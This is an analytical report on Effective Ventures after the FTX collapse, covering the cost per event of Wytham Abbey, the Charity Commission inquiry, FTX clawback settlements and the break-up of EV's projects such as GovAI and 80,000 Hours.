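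Some effective altruists blamed the low price on EV's hurry to get rid of an embarrassing property. EV replied that waiting for the market to recover would have been property speculation, and that it preferred to put its energy and money into charitable projects. The sale took about eighteen months, which does not look like a panic, but nobody knows whether waiting another year or two would have brought a higher price.

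The property figures in EV's last accounts before the sale imply that the house had cost about £15.05 million, presumably including fees or improvements. The loss on the building was therefore about £9.05 million (about $12 million at the exchange rate used for the grants), or 60% of the cost. Zabel's team had wrongly expected a cost in the low millions of dollars and thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost.

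The loss would have paid for more than 600 grants of the average size that EV made to individuals in the year to June 2022. In 2021, Open Philanthropy was looking for more ways to spend money and did not have to choose between buying the abbey and funding grants. By 2024 it did have to make such choices, and most of the money was still tied up in the unsold house.

Roughly estimating the cost per event requires some assumptions, because EV has not published a full account of the project. The table below leaves out the estate agents' fees and the running costs before July 2022 and after June 2025.

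| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the building | £9.05m | Implied cost minus sale price |
| Running costs, year to June 2023 | £0.96m | Assumed to equal the following year's |
| Running costs, year to June 2024 | £0.96m | Spending from the restricted Wytham fund |
| Running costs, year to June 2025 | £0.19m | Other costs charged to the house, minus estimated depreciation |
| Total | £11.2m | |

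The number of events is uncertain too. The house hosted seven trial groups and then about 30 events in its first full year. In its last ten months it would have held about 25 more at the same pace, or 33 if it was on course for its target of 40 a year. That makes 62 to 70 events in all, at a total cost of roughly £160,000 to £180,000 each. Zabel's range for hiring a venue comes to about £22,000 to £75,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Wytham because its running costs included staff and probably food, which a venue may charge for separately, although food for a workshop would not cost £100,000.

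Most of the difference comes from the fall in the price of the house. If EV had lost only £2 million on the building, the cost would have been about £60,000 to £65,000 per event, well within the range for hired venues. If EV had used the house for ten years at 40 events a year, a £9 million loss would have added only about £23,000 to the cost of each event. Zabel's model was reasonable for a house that held its value or that EV kept for a long time, but EV stopped using this one after two years and sold it in a weak market.

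It is not possible to say how much of this money went on AI safety, because Effective Ventures (EV) reports the number of workshops and conferences without dividing them by subject. One of the events was a 2023 research retreat organised by ACS, a research group working on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The retreat brought alignment researchers together with people who study active inference, a theory of how brains and other systems predict their surroundings and act on them. If half of all the events were about AI safety, which is only a guess, there would have been 31 to 35 of them over the life of the project. EV also did not publish figures for how many guests later entered the field, which matter most for judging a purchase that Open Philanthropy justified by its effect on careers.

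### The case for keeping it

Cotton-Barratt accepted that the house was a less attractive proposition in 2024 than when EV bought it, but he was not sure that closing it was right. The staff had sorted out the building and their own procedures, and he expected the movement to grow and to produce more people able to run good workshops. He guessed that continued funding might look unwise by 2026 and quite wise by the early 2030s. He admitted that the speed of progress in AI complicated this argument. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, benefits from the venue in the 2030s will come too late.

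An alignment researcher who had organised or attended several events there, including the ACS retreat, also regretted the closure. He thought the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both fields and been valuable for his work, and that being near Oxford had helped. He found the large halls used for the movement's main conferences bleak by comparison. He observed that almost nobody complained when groups hired venues that cost more per person per day. He disclosed interests including friends on several sides of the dispute and an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy.

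His evidence deserves some weight, because the people at a research retreat are in the best position to judge whether it helped them. But guests at a pleasant house tend to want it to stay open. Daniel also thought the staff had run the project well, and recommended the sale because he thought the benefits were too small for the price. One good retreat doesn't show that he was wrong about the average.

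Other critics accepted that EV might have to sell the house but saw no reason to stop holding events there in the meantime. They argued that organisers could have kept booking it, since a buyer for such a house can take many months to appear and more months to move in.

The accounts give this idea some support. By the estimates in the table, the house cost about £0.96 million to run in its last year of events and £0.19 million the next year, when it held none. Keeping it open would therefore have added about £0.78 million a year. At 30 to 40 events a year, that is £19,000 to £26,000 per event, close to the bottom of Zabel's range for hiring a venue near a main centre. EV would have made the loss on the building either way.

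Keeping the house open for events until the sale would have been worthwhile only if the events were valuable enough, and Daniel's finding counts against that. On the figures above, running costs in the last year were about £29,000 to £39,000 per event. If those costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay, it valued an average event at less than that, and perhaps at less than the £19,000 to £26,000 needed to keep the house open. Daniel did not work this out, because his evaluation did not cover what to do with the house before the sale and Open Philanthropy did not advise EV on it. EV kept the heating on, and the house hosted no more events.

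## The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK was already answering questions from its regulator, the Charity Commission, when critics found out about Wytham Abbey in December 2022. On 19 November, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the trustees had sent the Commission a serious incident report, which charities use to disclose events that harm or threaten people, money, property or reputation. They reported that EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, and that two trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The Commission asked for more information, and on 2 December the trustees replied that they had taken steps to exclude those two from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

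The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 and announced it on 30 January 2023. It set out to examine how far the charity's assets were at risk, whether the trustees were protecting them, and how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with its funders. It published its findings on 22 May 2024.

### What an inquiry allows and what it implies

The Commission mainly looks at whether trustees, who are legally responsible for a charity, carry out their duties. It does not investigate crime or tax and cannot prosecute anyone, so it passes such matters to the police or the tax authority.

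The Charity Commission's *Statutory inquiries into charities* says the Commission is likely to open an inquiry when it sees signs of misconduct or mismanagement, or the potential for them, when it needs powers that it has only during an inquiry, or when it wants to protect public trust in charities. Misconduct means an act or omission that the person knew, or ought to have known, was criminal, unlawful or improper. Mismanagement is broader and includes anything that may lead a charity to misuse its resources. Those resources may include the charity's reputation, so a scandal can concern the Commission even when no money is missing.

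Opening an inquiry is not in itself a finding of wrongdoing, unless the wrongdoing is already clear and the Charity Commission takes immediate control, for example by suspending a trustee. It took no such step at EV UK. In its January announcement, *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, the Commission found "no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at this time" but saw potential risks to the charity's assets.

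An inquiry is still much more serious than an exchange of letters. If there is doubt about whether trustees did their duty, they have to show that they did. Missing a deadline to provide documents counts as misconduct, and knowingly giving the Commission false information is a crime. The table compares the Commission's main powers with the actions it listed at the end of the EV inquiry.

| Power | Use at EV UK |
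|---|---|
| Order people to provide documents or written answers | Several times, to trustees and third parties |
| Enter premises and seize documents under a magistrate's warrant | None listed |
| Freeze a bank account or restrict payments | None listed |
| Suspend or remove a trustee | None listed |
| Appoint an interim manager to run the charity | None listed |
| Give formal advice on running the charity | Once, on 3 January 2024 |

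The power to restrict payments could have affected AI safety careers directly. Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student who ended up at GovAI, has an employment contract with EV. If the Commission had restricted EV UK's payments, her salary might have needed its consent, and so might the wages of careers advisers and course organisers. As it was, the projects carried on. Effective Ventures reported 5,484 people at CEA's main conferences in the year to June 2023, nearly twice as many as the year before, although the inquiry only opened almost halfway through the 2022–23 year.

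In January 2023, nobody at EV could be sure that the inquiry would go so well. Howie Lempel, who had become EV UK's interim chief executive the previous November, told the movement in *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (Lempel, 2023) that possible outcomes ranged from no action to the replacement of trustees. Some of his readers looked for precedents. One skimmed the ten oldest reports on the Commission's website and found about four charities that had closed and four more where the Commission had taken action over trustees.

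That record was alarming, but it was a poor basis for predicting what would happen to EV. Another reader pointed out that many of those inquiries had involved obvious wrongdoing from the start. A third guessed that the Commission needs less reason to investigate a large charity than a small one, but that EV would also have to meet a higher standard. EV itself had also reported the problem.

### Protecting the FTX money

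The Commission's most favourable finding was that the trustees had kept the money from FTX separate from the charity's other funds and had obtained a "defence against money laundering" from Britain's National Crime Agency.

EV needed the defence because the money might have belonged to FTX's defrauded customers. Anyone in Britain who moves money they suspect comes from crime risks committing an offence, even if they had no part in the original crime. The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) also warns that a small amount of criminal money can taint a whole asset. Ringfencing helped because, in an ordinary bank account, FTX's money could have caused trouble for projects that had never received any of it.

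To get the defence, an applicant writes to the agency's financial intelligence unit before moving the money. The applicant explains the suspicion, describes the property and sets out exactly what they intend to do with it. The unit will not consider an open-ended request or a choice between two transactions. It has seven working days to refuse, according to a government circular, *Criminal Finances Act extending the moratorium period for suspicious activity reports* (2018). If it does not refuse in that time, the applicant can go ahead and has a defence against prosecution for money laundering. A refusal starts a further 31-day wait, which senior law enforcement officers can apply to extend.

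People often call this "consent", but the National Crime Agency stresses that a defence is not approval or clearance and does not mean the money is clean. The agency received more than 57,000 requests for a defence in the year to March 2024. EV's successful request therefore shows that the trustees recognised the danger and followed the proper procedure. It did not settle who owned the money, and FTX's estate could still sue for it. The Commission did not publish which transaction EV had asked about.

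The ringfenced money was roughly £3.55 million, equal to about 6% of EV UK's income in the year to June 2022. EV UK later returned FTX's money under a settlement with the estate. The Commission took no part in the negotiations, and EV told it about the decision afterwards.

### Two trustees with FTX roles

Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation while he was a trustee of EV UK, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission did not name them, but Lempel had named both on the day of the announcement. The Commission found that it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. For example, a CEA manager discussing next year's budget with Beckstead might not have known whether he was speaking as a trustee or on behalf of the donor.

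EV UK's governing document explained how to manage a conflict of interest, but the charity gave trustees and employees no formal training or guidance on what counted as one or how to raise it. It began requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined the board only in October 2022, a month before FTX failed, so the rule was not a response to the scandal.

Despite these gaps, the Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX Foundation's money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. The finding has some weight because the Commission used its legal powers to get documents from third parties, rather than relying only on the trustees' accounts. Still, a charity that doesn't ask its trustees about conflicts has fewer records for an investigator to find. Zach Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later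 said, more bluntly than the Commission, that EV had a conflicts policy but the board did not discuss it regularly, and that its culture did not encourage trustees to suggest that a colleague stay out of a decision.

Excluding Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX was right, but EV UK's board had only five members. Another trustee resigned in February 2023, and the remaining four signed a public statement as the whole board that month. Only two of them, Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley, could still make decisions about FTX, and Zabel also worked for Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder. Even with the new chief executives in place, the EV boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, on top of their other work for the charities.

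Beckstead left both EV boards on 23 August 2023. Rose and lincolnq (2023), in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, explained that he could not contribute enough while he had to stay out of matters related to FTX. MacAskill left EV UK's board for a similar reason, as FTX had come to affect so many other decisions that he was missing a large part of the board's work. Earlier that year he had announced that he intended to leave, but he stayed while EV looked for replacements. The Commission did not remove either of them.

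### Financial rules

EV UK's failure to follow its own financial policies became more serious as its income grew to £62.0 million in the year to June 2023. The Charity Commission called the lack of control a weak point and accepted that EV had since corrected it.

It gave no examples. An obvious candidate is the projects that had spent FTX grants before the money arrived, which Robinson called a clear mistake. The reforms he described closely fit that problem. EV set rules on when a project could spend money and how much it had to keep in reserve, and planned how to wind down a project's spending in an orderly way if its funding ran out. It also hired more experienced finance staff.

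EV tightened its checks on donors too. It had a policy before November 2022, but Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it. Afterwards EV checked the background of everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. It also became more willing to turn down donors because of doubts about their character. Robinson thought even the new checks would probably have missed the fraud at FTX, because EV's screening tool relied mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour. He thought catching the fraud would have required at least an expert financial audit, which a charity can hardly demand from every large donor.

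### The safeguarding report

On 12 February 2023 the trustees filed a second serious incident report after learning of what the Charity Commission calls "a historic safeguarding incident involving one of the former trustees". The incident took place before that person joined the board. Safeguarding means protecting people who come into contact with a charity from harm.

The Commission did not name the former trustee. In *A statement and an apology*, published on 20 February, Cotton-Barratt (2023) wrote that he was the unnamed "influential figure" in a *Time* article on sexual harassment. He said that the events had happened more than five years earlier and that he had made significant mistakes. He apologised and announced that he had resigned from EV UK's board. Zabel and colleagues dated his resignation to 11 February, the day before the trustees' second report.

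The trustees investigated the incident and, according to the Charity Commission, found no similar systematic or wider issues in the charity beyond "this isolated serious incident". They also found that EV needed clearer processes for handling complaints. They revised their safeguarding policies, which the Commission judged to be generally in line with its guidance but thought could be more robust. It gave them formal advice about this, and the only formal advice in its list of actions is dated 3 January 2024.

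EV's own boards went further. They had hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate both Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the response of CEA's community health team, which deals with complaints in the movement. EV published conclusions covering his conduct on several occasions. It also reported that a member of the team had known about the incident since 2021, but that the full boards heard of it only after the *Time* article, and that the team had no clear policy on when to tell them. Trustees cannot report an incident they don't know about to the regulator, so this was a serious gap in EV's governance as well as in its handling of complaints.

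### "No wrongdoing"

By May 2024 the Charity Commission had concluded that Effective Ventures' trustees acted diligently and quickly after FTX's collapse. It also found weaknesses in the charity and its governance, which the trustees tried to correct as soon as they could. On the day the findings came out, Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry "has found no wrongdoing". That summary is defensible, though generous, since the Commission made no finding of misconduct or mismanagement. The Commission did not put it that way in its final report, but it had written in January 2023, before gathering its evidence, that there was no indication of wrongdoing.

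EV's choice of quotations was more misleading. EV welcomed the conclusion that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity" but left out the first half of the sentence, where the Commission explains that "these things" are weaknesses. It also did not mention the safeguarding report. On the movement's online forum, a reader answered a similar summary with a "less rosy" set of extracts from the Commission's findings, and the summary's writer agreed that the full report gave a more rounded picture.

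The praise and the criticism mostly concern different periods. The trustees did well after FTX failed, while the missing declarations, lack of training and neglected financial policies all date from before, when the charity was taking FTX's money. In Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024), Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said the charity was now "on a surer footing for the future".

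It is harder to say how much of that improvement the Commission caused. Robinson wrote in October 2024 that none of EV's reforms resulted from the Commission's recommendations, and that EV had made every reform the Commission mentioned on its own initiative. The dates mostly support him. EV began strengthening its finance and legal teams before the inquiry opened, and the Commission gave its formal advice a year later, when most of the work was done. Robinson did not say whether EV revised its safeguarding policies again after receiving that advice.

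A regulator can also influence a charity without recommending anything. Robinson said EV hired lawyers to investigate its links with FTX partly to show the Commission "appropriate proactivity". Trustees who know that a regulator will read their minutes have a strong reason to fix problems before it asks. EV might have made the same reforms without an inquiry, but perhaps not all of them in one year.

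Robinson thought EV should have sorted out the legal relationship between its British and American charities long before the crisis, when it would have been cheaper and less stressful than doing it in a hurry. He also had trouble finding people to do the work. One person who wanted a career writing policies of this kind was reluctant to start at a charity under intense scrutiny.

### Questions the Commission left open

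The Commission examined whether EV UK's trustees had protected the charity's money and run the charity properly. It did not set out to discover what they or other leaders of the movement had heard about Bankman-Fried's character before November 2022, or assess whether Wytham Abbey was worth its price. It also did not ask whether the scandal had put students off AI safety, which is outside a charity regulator's remit. A favourable report from the Commission is therefore not evidence that recruitment was unharmed.

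More surprisingly, the inquiry's published findings on relationships between trustees and funders deal only with FTX. The Commission wrote nothing about Open Philanthropy, which gave EV far more than FTX did and employed one of EV UK's trustees. Perhaps it examined the arrangement and saw no problem, or perhaps it considered only the funder that had failed. In general advice to other charities, it warned that conflicts are more likely on small boards and where a charity deals with organisations in which its trustees have interests. Both were true of EV UK even after Beckstead and MacAskill had left its board.

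### The investigation by Mintz

The Commission could not investigate whether anyone at EV had known about the fraud at FTX, because that would have been a criminal matter. EV had already hired Mintz, an American law firm, to look into its relationship with FTX. The lawyer in charge had spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that later convicted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023.

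That December, Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that Mintz had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of EV knew of the fraud. EV did not publish the report. Robinson explained that publication could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive legal privilege, which prevents an opponent from using a client's communications with its lawyers.

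EV chose and paid the investigators, and readers cannot check their work. But there is good evidence from elsewhere on the narrow question of who knew about the fraud. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him, and according to the Mintz lawyer, they said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. They had good reason to cooperate with prosecutors and no obvious reason to protect a charity in Oxford.

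Someone who knew nothing about the fraud could still have had good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried. Some of his early colleagues left Alameda, his hedge fund, in 2018 after a dispute with him, and one forum reader wrote that people who had worked with him had described witnessing serious dishonesty. The *New Yorker* later reported that in July 2022 someone had warned a private online group of the movement's leaders that the authorities were investigating him. Mintz's published conclusion does not cover who received such warnings or what they did about them.

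### The dispute over a public investigation

Rebecca Kagan was on the board of EV US during the crisis and resigned in 2023. Kagan (2024) wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that she left because of significant disagreements with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after FTX's collapse. She thought some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, and that they were uninterested in reforms or investigations after the fraud came out. She called Mintz's investigation narrow and focused mainly on EV's legal exposure. She wanted an outside investigation of the movement's mistakes, with published results, and thought CEA was a logical organisation to arrange it.

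Her allegations deserve attention because she had sat on one of the boards she was criticising. She gave no names or examples, so readers cannot test the allegations from her statement alone. One supporter of an investigation later softened the description of Mintz's work as narrow, because it might have covered subjects such as conflicts of interest. He could not be sure because EV had not published the scope of that work.

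Robinson, by then also chief executive of CEA, responded to the general case for an investigation in October 2024. He doubted that one would find much that the courts, journalists and authors had not. People with unpublished information had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out the details, so readers would have little reason to trust the result. He thought people would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and an outsider would struggle to understand it. Mintz's investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, excluding staff time, which is about 40 times the average grant EV made to individuals in the year to June 2022.

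A person involved in the movement's response told one forum reader that many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting. That may be a simpler reason why these busy people did not organise an investigation, but it did not help members who did not know what the leaders knew.

Members of the movement also disagreed about what an investigation could teach them. One argued that rumours are a hopeless way to detect fraud, so it hardly matters how well leaders handled the rumours about Bankman-Fried. He would have preferred to study the financial controls that the law imposes on public companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed that rumours were a poor safeguard but saw this as a reason to investigate. He thought the leaders were still relying on rumours to protect the movement from bad actors, and that a detailed account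 of how this had failed might persuade them to find something better. The first member replied that the main obstacle was a lack of expertise in preventing fraud, which an investigation would not supply.

The sceptics have the better argument if the aim is to catch the next fraud, because a charity learns more about that from an auditor than from a history of who heard what in 2018. But Kagan was asking about the judgement of particular leaders. As another reader argued, if somebody had said that Bankman-Fried might be dishonest but was still worth backing for the good his money could do, members ought to know that before trusting the person again, and audits and donor checks would not reveal it.

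Robinson's cost estimate is also less persuasive for an investigation of this kind. Mintz had to prepare EV for possible legal action and examine tens of thousands of documents. An investigator who asked only which leaders had received warnings, and what they did next, could interview far fewer people. Getting them to talk would be harder. EV's lawyers had repeatedly advised against public statements about FTX, and for several months after the collapse EV required staff and trustees to get approval before making any. MacAskill tried several times to publish something while he was a trustee, and the lawyers strongly advised EV not to let him. By October 2024 EV had lifted most of its restrictions, but people could still refuse to answer, and a private investigator would have lacked the Charity Commission's powers to compel them.

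## Repayment to FTX's creditors and the break-up of Effective Ventures

The lawyers at Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, yet EV gave back every dollar it had received from FTX in 2022. It did so mostly because of American bankruptcy law, which lets the people who manage a bankrupt company's estate reverse some of its earlier payments and share the money among its creditors. This is called a clawback, and it can succeed against a recipient who did nothing wrong.

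### Which payments the estate could reclaim

The most important rule for FTX's grantees covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, which include everything the Future Fund paid. Under the United States Code, the estate can reverse such a payment if the company made it to defraud creditors. The estate can also reverse it without proving bad intent if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result.

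Suppose FTX had spent $100,000 on office chairs and given another $100,000 to a student conference. The furniture shop can keep its money, because FTX got chairs worth about that much. The conference organisers may have to repay the grant, since they gave FTX nothing that its creditors could sell.

Acting in good faith gives recipients little protection, because they can keep a payment only to the extent that they gave the company something of value in exchange. An exception for charitable donations, generally up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, covers only gifts from "a natural person", and FTX was a company.

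Some grantees focused more on a 90-day rule, the only period that Howcroft's article mentioned. The United States Code (2024) allows an estate to reverse payments that an insolvent company made on existing debts in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, so that the company cannot pay favoured creditors first. A grant is usually a gift rather than payment of a debt, so the two-year rule was the greater danger. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, written by an Open Philanthropy lawyer, warned grantees about both rules. It described two-year claims as harder to prove, less common and likely to target larger or irregular payments.

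According to *Enhancing the Estate*, a legal guide, an estate can sometimes go back further than two years by taking over a claim that one of the company's creditors would have had under state law. The estate can recover money from the first recipient or anyone further down the chain, except a later recipient who gave value in good faith and without knowing that the transfer could be reversed (FindLaw, 2024). A careers adviser whose salary came from an FTX grant was presumably safe, having worked for the money, but a student living on a grant that EA Funds had made with FTX's money was in a weaker position.

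Under the United States Code's *Limitations on avoiding powers*, the estate generally had two years to sue, so its deadline was November 2024, which it apparently did not extend. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe after that date if the estate had not sued them and they had not signed an agreement giving it more time. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline.

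### Recipients in Britain

An American court might have had power over a British recipient. In the bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, Judge Glenn held that a foreign defendant needs only "minimum contacts" with the United States as a whole to fall under the court's jurisdiction, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. He treated the payments as domestic because they came from a Delaware company. Sullivan (2025) reported in *FTX Trust Says Bankruptcy Laws Apply To Binance Founder* that FTX's recovery trust was still arguing in September 2025 that American bankruptcy law applies abroad. That case concerned $1.76 billion, far more than a student's stipend.

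If the estate wins in America, it still has to collect the money in Britain. The UK Supreme Court considered this kind of judgment in *Rubin and another v Eurofinance SA and others* (2012). By four to one, the judges held that English courts will enforce such judgments only if the defendant submitted to the foreign court's jurisdiction, according to XXIV, the chambers of a barrister on the winning side. They also ruled out enforcement through the Cross-Border Insolvency Regulations 2006, according to Twenty Essex, another set of chambers.

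A researcher in Cambridge with no American property could therefore have ignored an American lawsuit with some confidence. Arguing the case in the American court might have removed that protection. The estate might also have sued in Britain under British law, where the time limit could be longer. A grantee in New Zealand thought the estate might sue there under local law. He doubted that FTX's lawyers would bother with a small grant, but he did not expect to be completely certain he was safe from a claim until a six-year limit had passed.

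This is reassuring for somebody who can afford legal advice, but in early 2023 most grantees did not know any of it. EV UK also had more to lose than an individual did, because its projects raised money and employed people in America through EV US, and the Charity Commission was investigating it.

### The two settlements

On 14 November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware court to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with EV US (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). EV UK settled separately, and Robinson announced in December that the two charities had paid $26,786,503 in total. EV UK paid $4,246,503 of this, so EV US's share was $22,540,000.

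The total equals everything the two charities received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, so it also shows how much of the announced funding arrived. The Future Fund had listed $30.6 million for four EV projects. EV received $26.8 million, but according to a comment in a forum thread started by Habryka, $2.5 million of that was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, and about $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds. Neither is one of the four projects, so at most $23.5 million can have reached them through EV. About $7 million or more of their announced grants therefore probably never arrived.

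Settling a claim by paying all of it is unusual. A commenter in the same thread thought EV US had probably decided that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments. The commenter also suggested that EV US might have expected to save money by fighting but thought the damage to its reputation would be too great. In return for full repayment, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Most of that dated from 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to prove that Bankman-Fried's hedge fund was insolvent so early. By this count, EV US repaid about 89% of all it had ever received.

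The Supreme Court's ruling gave EV UK a better legal argument for refusing. According to Effective Ventures, the charity took independent legal advice before settling, but it did not publish that advice. Settling still looks sensible, because the charity had already set the money aside and $4.2 million was a small sum to fight over while the Charity Commission was scrutinising it.

EV made the repayment partly from FTX money it still had and partly from other donations, whose original donors had agreed to their use for the settlement. Robinson did not name these donors. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying, which is plausible because it was EV's largest funder, but EV did not confirm this.

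EV promised that new donations would not go towards the settlements. It had already secured the money, and no project would have to contribute funds from other donors. EV said this publicly because it did not want a misunderstanding to disrupt CEA's fundraising. The court filing had appeared in November, shortly before many people make end-of-year donations, and one reader had asked whether ordinary donors to the Long-Term Future Fund would end up paying FTX's creditors.

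The promise protected the projects' budgets, but if Open Philanthropy paid part of the settlement, it had less money for other grants, perhaps including AI safety grants to people who had never dealt with EV or FTX.

### Other grantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American research group, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC admitted that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money on work they would not otherwise have done.

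Habryka's organisation did not return its grants voluntarily, and FTX's estate filed a complaint over six transfers made between March and October 2022. People on the movement's forum asked him why he had not repaid the money or settled, as EV had.

Most recoveries from charities did not require a lawsuit. According to the independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024, quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without litigation, and had decided that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovering. If the $70 million includes EV's settlements, as seems likely, EV paid nearly two fifths of it.

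The cut-off for "smallest" was not public. Molly, who worked at Open Philanthropy, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had been sent clawback letters. One person with a small grant waited until the deadline had passed, then gave the whole amount to global health charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty.

No British grantee outside EV appears to have announced a repayment. Their grants on the Future Fund's lists ranged from $7,500 to $470,000, so FTX's lawyers may have ignored some and pursued others. Recipients also had good reason to keep quiet. In her posts, Molly advised readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments.

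### The decision to close EV

In November 2023 EV's trustees decided to turn its projects into independent organisations and take on no new projects. The FTX claim had shown that one project's donor could endanger the others. A charity with a lot of money and a dozen activities also gives people more reasons to sue it. Once the projects were separate, a claim against CEA, for example, would not threaten salaries at GovAI.

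The projects also needed different things from EV. CEA had good reason to discuss FTX in public because its members wanted answers. A project that did not present itself as part of effective altruism would have taken on legal risk for no benefit by doing so. EV's restrictive rule on public statements protected such projects but made CEA's work harder. Robinson thought other policies had the same problem, because the projects differed in how much risk they would accept. Most of the projects wanted to leave EV.

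Supervision was also limited. EV's trustees worked more hours than most charity trustees, but had less time for each project because EV had so many. Every project operating on both sides of the Atlantic also had to deal with two boards and, from January 2023, two chief executives.

Every trustee who had been on either board when FTX collapsed had left by October 2024, partly because of burnout. The turnover is better evidence of how hard EV was to run than of a completely new board coming in to close it. According to *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a listing of charity data, only one of EV UK's three current trustees, Lincoln Quirk, had joined by November 2023. Eli Rose and Patrick Gruban joined the following February and March. Robinson struggled to recruit leaders for a charity that was about to close, and remained chief executive of EV US while running CEA because a long search had failed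 to find a replacement.

EV might have been able to continue. By late 2023 it had fixed many of its management problems, and even during the crisis other organisations had asked to join. Robinson agreed that effective altruism would benefit from a fiscal sponsor but thought it better to start a new one than to repair EV, which had a bad reputation and a double structure.

As independent organisations, the projects each have to arrange their own payroll, accounts, insurance and legal advice, which is harder for a small team than for 80,000 Hours. Robinson and the trustees, who were judging their own decision, did not expect the split to reduce the projects' impact much. Their view is reasonable for organisations with established donors and managers.

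New projects probably lost more. BlueDot and GovAI had used EV's staff and legal status while they were still small. In 2025, someone with a grant and a plan for an AI safety course first had to find another sponsor or set up an organisation. Robinson heard that people wanted a replacement, but warned that running one well would be difficult.

### The projects after EV

Effective Ventures gives the departure dates and describes the projects' work in its accounts for the year to June 2025, which the trustees signed in January 2026.

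| Project | Left EV UK | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | Research, training and advice on AI policy |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | How to handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | Careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 | Online fellowship for teenagers |
| BlueDot Impact | No date given; its EV fund was empty by June 2025 | Courses on using a career to solve pressing problems |
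| CEA | Still part of EV in January 2026 | Conferences, student groups and the online forum |

GovAI changed least. It still researched AI policy and trained people for the field, but as its own legal entity. Hannah, the imaginary student, would have had a new employer from November 2024 but probably much the same job.

During its last months at EV, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy to concentrate on advanced AI. The accounts attribute the change to "recent technological developments". Progress in AI is enough to explain it, though distance from effective altruism's scandals may have been a welcome side effect. Leaving EV that same spring made the change simpler, because 80,000 Hours no longer shared a charity with projects that worked on poverty and animal welfare.

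Forethought's work changed even more. In 2022 it was promoting MacAskill's book. By early 2025 it was writing papers on how AI progress might suddenly speed up and on international governance of very capable systems, and had recruited three people for this research. FTX's failure does not explain this change of subject either.

BlueDot had almost fully separated from EV UK by the middle of 2024. Its fund there paid out £539,487 in the year to June 2024 and £24,443 the following year. In 2022 BlueDot offered courses on several subjects, but it now presents itself on its website mainly as a way into AI safety. Like 80,000 Hours, it had an obvious reason to make this change once far more people wanted to work on AI.

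CEA has kept its broad purpose of supporting the effective altruism community, though it set up a team for special events on AI in the year to June 2025. It was due to merge with EA Funds on 1 July 2025, reuniting two of EV's former projects while the others were separating. CEA agreed to cover a deficit of £141,442 in EA Funds' operating budget. Robinson planned to give CEA a board of five once it became independent.

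The group of organisations around EV's Oxford office, Trajan House, has also shrunk. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research institutes that shared the building, have both closed. Neither was an EV project, so their closures were not part of its break-up. EV UK transferred one office lease during the year and another soon afterwards, and its future rent commitments fell from £3.5 million to about £55,000. It received £9,091 towards desk space and room bookings at Trajan House for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, so people entering the field still had some use of the building.

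### EV UK's accounts and closure

EV UK's income fell from £31.7 million in the year to June 2024 to £12.1 million the following year. The fall is weak evidence that donors had turned against its projects, because many of them now gave to the new organisations instead. 80,000 Hours, GovAI and donations that EV had passed on through Giving What We Can accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall. Open Philanthropy provided £7.1 million, or 59%, of the remaining income.

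Spending rose slightly to £37.5 million, but £8.6 million of that was the fall in the value of Wytham Abbey. The average number of employees fell from 109 to 68.

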